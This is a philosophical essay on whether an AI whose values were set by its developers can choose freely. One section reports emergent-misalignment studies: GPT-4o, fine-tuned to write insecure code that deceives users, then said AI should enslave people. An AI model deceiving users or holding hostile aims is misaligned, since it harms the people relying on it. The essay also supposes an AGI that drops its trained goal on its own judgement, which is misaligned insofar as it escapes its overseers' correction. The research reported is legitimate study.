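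A defender of the hard line might say that our anger at the psychologists distracts us from Sally's own guilt. To test this, De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who undergoes the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm. Nobody manipulated her, and she still seems innocent. In another version, whether the woman will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint is undetermined until the last moment, and she seems no more responsible than Sally. If that is right, wiring an AGI to a source of real randomness would not make its installed values its own.

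### Finding a difference in its history

Semler imagines that an extraterrestrial, TJ, arrives on Earth speaking English, and a group of philosophers has to decide whether TJ is a moral agent. She asks whether it would matter if they later learned that TJ's parents had conceived it in the usual way, that somebody had designed it in a laboratory, or that a powerful magician had conjured it.

Sally's case suggests that history does matter. She has the same values as Chuck, who enjoyed torturing animals when he was young and deliberately set out to get rid of his misgivings about it. Sally's values arrived overnight. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, Chuck is responsible and Sally is not, because she has had no chance to come to see herself as answerable for acting on her new values.

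So Fischer excuses Plum in Case 1 but not in Case 2. In Case 2 the neuroscientists overrode nothing, and he thinks the mechanisms they gave Plum can still be Plum's own. By the same reasoning, an AGI could own its dispositions even though developers chose the starting point, as long as it had acted on them, seen the results and come to accept that it was answerable for them. If the developers then retrained it overnight to favour the hospital's figures, it would be in Sally's position.

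After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further. It is hard to say whether this training replaces values of the network's own or helps to create an agent where there was none. The latter seems more plausible, because a pure text predictor will continue a saint's diary as readily as a swindler's letter. But developers go on adjusting their models for a long time, and at some point they may be changing an existing agent instead of creating one.

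*Artificial Moral Agency* defends a stricter condition, based on work by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. An agent acts autonomously only if the *causal source* of the action is not something another agent did. The causal source is the earlier cause whose connection with the action holds most reliably when other things vary. Diana's design is the causal source of Ernie's action because she would have built him differently if she had wanted a different event, and she knew enough to allow for any change in his surroundings. Ordinary parents' wishes are not so reliably connected with what their children do at thirty. This supports the distinction Hakli and Mäkelä need between designing an agent and raising a child, but it also limits their conclusion. Design usually undermines autonomy on this account, but engineers could avoid the problem by leaving an agent's dispositions to chance or evolution.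 According to the thesis, evolution is the more achievable option.

Suppose engineers let one robot's values evolve, then write the same values into a second robot by hand. The two would make the same decisions for the same reasons, and nobody would have overridden anything in either, but the condition oddly implies that only the first would be free. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, also rejects Mele's second premise, so the search for a relevant difference continues. De Marco and Cyr mention a general worry that, whatever condition a philosopher proposes, an opponent can usually invent a manipulated agent who satisfies it.

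### Training and upbringing

Whether an AGI's makers are a special threat to its freedom depends on how closely training resembles an upbringing.

A network starts from random numbers, but its developers choose its architecture and what it learns from, whereas nobody picks a child's genes. Most of the material it learns from comes from millions of writers who were not trying to make an agent, so the developers design the result less fully than Diana does. *Artificial Moral Agency* raises a different problem. A system that learns right and wrong from feedback or human data may defer to people, treating what they say or do as settling the matter, and on some views such deference is incompatible with autonomy. Small children also defer, but they gradually stop by asking why.

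Parents teach more by giving reasons than developers do, but this is a difference of degree. A father who explains that hitting hurts gives his daughter a reason, which she can dispute. In training, a procedure adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of examples, and there is no step at which the network can object. This is uncomfortably like what happened to Sally. But a girl also acquires her accent, her fear of dogs and much of her sense of what is disgusting without anybody offering her a reason, and developers can include explanations in what a model learns from.

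Developers also have much more power to select than parents, who get one attempt at each child. Developers can train several versions of a system, test them, and discard the ones they dislike. In this respect they resemble Diana, though they know far less than she does about what their choices will lead to.

Makers usually have a purpose in mind, too. Bartek Chomanski considers artificial people programmed to find their deepest fulfilment in serving human beings. He thinks this is manipulative, because it leaves the servants with only one realistic career even if they can reflect on their desires. The objection is to the purpose and the narrowness of the life, so it would also apply to parents who brought up a daughter to want nothing except to look after them.

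The most important difference between raising a child and training present systems may be that a child's upbringing ends. An adult can move out and stop listening to their parents, but a company can retrain, copy or delete its model at any time. An AGI under that sort of control would be closer to Case 1 than Case 2. That control depends on who owns the machine and what they may do to it, and laws or engineering could change it.

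### An option nobody foresaw

Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do, whereas the bed system's engineers did not know that it would suggest the recovery room. This may make the suggestion seem more the system's own. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) gives this idea some support. Simple artefacts get their meaning from what people use them for, but an AI system can follow a course that does not depend directly on its creators, and its internal states can come to mean something that its creators neither know nor have any use for.

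However, the recovery room was a new means to an end the engineers had chosen. Suppose Pereboom's neuroscientists make Plum selfish enough to kill White, and he then invents a method of killing her that astonishes them. He may deserve some credit for ingenuity, but hardly anyone who excused him before would now say that he killed her freely. Similarly, the idea of the recovery room might be the bed system's own even though the aim of finding beds is not.

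It would not settle the matter either if the end itself surprised the engineers. Nobody foresaw how the storm would affect Natalie's values, and those values still do not seem to be hers. Fischer's point about intentions also implies that the engineers' ignorance does not make the system freer, if Diana's detailed plan does not make Ernie less free.

The system has a stronger claim to free choice on the causal-source account. If the recovery-room proposal depended far more on what the system noticed about the building and its patients than on anything its makers wanted, then the makers were not the proposal's source, and the analogy with Ernie is weaker. The engineers' surprise is a sign of what the proposal depended on, but does not itself weaken the analogy.

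### Three meanings of "emerge"

People who doubt that anyone could engineer free choice often say that it would have to emerge. They may mean that nobody could write it in by hand. Trained networks meet this condition, since developers write only the training procedure, which then sets the parameters. But it is hard to see why it should matter in itself whether the parameters were written by hand. Given enough time, an engineer could type the finished parameters into an empty machine, and that machine would choose in the same way as the original.

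They may mean instead that the designers could not predict it. This is close to *weak emergence*, in which a property of the whole follows from the parts but is hard to foresee. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One pattern of five squares, called a glider, moves diagonally across the grid. The rules do not mention gliders, but they determine everything a glider does, and often the only practical way to find out what a larger pattern will do is to run it. Networks frequently surprise their designers in this way, as when the hide-and-seek agents started riding on boxes. But developers can often forecast how much better a larger model will predict text, though not always which skills it will gain. Being hard to predict does not make something free, as the weather shows, and List's non-drinker is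 free despite being easy to predict.

*Strong emergence* is a much bolder idea. A strongly emergent property does not follow, even in principle, from a system's parts and their arrangement. If free choice is like this, we could not deduce whether a machine had it from any amount of engineering knowledge. Strong emergence is a metaphysical claim, and no experiment has settled whether anything in nature is strongly emergent.

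Part of the claim can be tested in digital computers. If a strongly emergent power changed what a computer did, some of its arithmetic would come out wrong, and technicians would treat the error as a hardware fault. A strongly emergent power that didn't affect the arithmetic would escape every test, but it would also give the machine no extra control over what it did. Nobody has checked a living brain nearly as thoroughly, so believers in strong emergence can still hope to find such a power there.

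The Sharif philosophers, drawing on Nancey Murphy and Warren Brown, say that free will requires *downward causation*, in which higher-level states such as values affect lower-level processes. If downward causation only means that a system with different values would carry out different operations, both a computer and List's account can satisfy the requirement. If it means that values interfere with the laws governing the system's parts, there is no good evidence that people satisfy it.

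### Ways of building a moral machine

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that useful robots would need a kind of free will, which engineers would have to design into them. He called the basic version *simple deterministic free will*. One part of the program works out the possible actions and their consequences, and another part picks the action whose consequences it prefers. By this standard, almost no animal behaviour shows free will, but some chess programs have it. List denies that chess programs have free will. In *Free Will – Even for Robots* (2000), McCarthy distinguished having choices from being conscious of them. A robot that was conscious of its choices could represent to itself "I can, but I won't".

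McCarthy's proposal shows that the bare structure of choosing does not have to emerge in any of the three senses. List suggests another reason to build it, since people can more easily understand a system with stable goals and a definite set of options. But McCarthy's robot takes its preferences as given, so he leaves open whose preferences they are.

Engineers can supply moral preferences in several ways. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguish *top-down* approaches, which start from explicit principles, from *bottom-up* ones, in which a system develops moral competence through learning or evolution. People can read explicit rules, but such rules work poorly in unfamiliar surroundings, even for simple tasks. According to Aeon's essay, an algorithm that makes a robot arm brew coffee in a laboratory will fail in an ordinary kitchen, because too many details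 might be relevant.

Turing proposed the bottom-up approach in 1950. He suggested building a *child machine* and educating it instead of programming an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a notebook from the stationer's, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, among other means, and would often have little idea of what was going on inside the pupil. Developers train networks in much the same way today, which weakens the engineers' claim that every choice the machine makes is really theirs. But a learner may draw the wrong lesson, and *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) warns that moral behaviour will not appear merely as a side effect of pursuing practical goals. It recommends giving an agent explicit values that appear in its reasoning and actually affect its decisions, so that people can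 judge its character as a whole.

Wallach and Allen expected that machines would need a mixture of the two approaches. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) describes a small example, which it calls an *artificial conscience*. One program, the player, learns to win text adventure games by trial and error. In every situation, a second program receives each available action as a sentence beginning with "I" and judges it morally, so that the player can avoid actions judged wrong. The paper presents the result as evidence that technology is not morally neutral, and attributes the player's good behaviour to the designers' intentions. This is a problem for anyone who wants the player to be good on its own account, because the more reliably the conscience does what its designers intended, the stronger the case for crediting the good behaviour to them.

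The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is a more ambitious mixture. The company uses the document, written largely for Claude itself, in training. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, but relies mainly on explaining values and cultivating judgement. Anthropic says it hopes that Claude will come to endorse these values as its own. Its reply to the objection about makers is close to Frankfurt's hard line. The company argues that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and that an agent can be free if its actions are a coherent, rational expression of who it is, and one that it endorses.

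The company concedes that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, so the company does not treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right. For the same reason, the endorsement is weak evidence that the values are Claude's own, as it would be for Chomanski's servants, who would also say that they loved their work.

### Dispositions that nobody specified

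Training can also produce dispositions that its designers never asked for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user it was insecure. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the further-trained model's rate was about 6%.

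The model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would deceive a user, and applied it far outside programming. The flawed code alone does not seem to have been the cause, because a control model showed no such change when it was trained on examples in which the assistant wrote the same code for users who said they needed it for a security class. In follow-up work at OpenAI, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the effect to an internal pattern associated with villainous characters. The researchers could strengthen or weaken the behaviour by adjusting this pattern, and training on a few hundred good examples was enough to remove the behaviour.

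These dispositions emerged in the first two senses, since nobody wrote them in and few people would have predicted them. But an agent can depart from its instructions without making a moral choice, and these dispositions still look more like Natalie's new values than Chuck's. The model did not adopt them for a reason, and nothing suggests it considered the alternatives.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim to have found something more like a system of values. They made up 500 possible outcomes, including gains of money and the saving of lives, and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then looked for a single set of scores that would account for the answers. The scores fitted the answers of more capable models better, and contradictory cycles, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, fell below 1% in the largest models. Some of the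 values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a trade-off that probably no one intended.

Other researchers doubt that the answers reveal values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the opinions models express often change with small differences in how a question is asked. When they repeated the comparison of lives and allowed GPT-4o to say it had no preference, it mostly gave that answer. This seriously weakens the evidence for an exchange rate between nationalities, because forcing the model to choose may have produced most of it. Forced choice does not explain as well why larger models are more consistent across hundreds of unrelated outcomes. But consistent answers do not establish that a value guides the model's actions. To show that, researchers would have to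 find that the model gives up something else for the sake of that value while carrying out a task.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiments show that training can give a system dispositions nobody planned, but not that the system has made them its own.

### Revising one's own values

Suppose developers train an AGI to keep a hospital's beds full. After reading many patients' letters over some months, it concludes that a full bed only ever mattered as a way of looking after someone. It stops pursuing occupancy for its own sake and doesn't go back to doing so even when its score falls. It now seems less like Plum and more like a person who has outgrown what her parents taught her.

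A sceptic will reply that the AGI must have judged its old goal by some other standard that also came from training. That is true, but it is equally true of the grown-up daughter. According to Aeon's essay, someone free of every influence of biology and society would have no reasons to choose anything. It is more reasonable to ask that the AGI be able to question each of its values, including the ones its makers cared about most, in the light of the others.

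Chomanski's servants can reflect, but they fail this test because their desire to serve is so strong that they always reach the same conclusion. Engineers could check an AGI for this failure by giving copies of it different evidence about how full beds affect patients. If every copy reached the conclusion its developers preferred, reflection would have made no difference. If the copies kept the goal when the evidence supported it and dropped it when the evidence did not, their values would depend more on the evidence than on their makers' wishes. That would largely meet the causal-source condition. It would also satisfy Fischer and Ravizza, provided the AGI had come to see itself as answerable for the change. Kane would still ask whether any of its revisions was a self-forming choice, and Mickelson's deeper worry, that nobody creates themselves, would still apply to both machines and people.

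Revising one's values does not guarantee better ones. Chuck revised his with great determination and became a man who killed without regret. Developers therefore have good reason to limit what an AGI can change about itself, and Anthropic, in its constitution, asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even when Claude disagrees. An agent can accept such a limit and still be free. A junior doctor may argue with a consultant, lose, and carry out the consultant's decision because she thinks hospitals are safer when juniors do that. But if training had made her unable to question whether the consultant should have the last word, she could not criticise her own deference, and that value would belong more to whoever had trained her.

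Most current language models stop learning when their training ends. If such a model reasoned that full beds should no longer be its goal, its developers would usually have to retrain it to make that change last, so they would decide whether the change stood.
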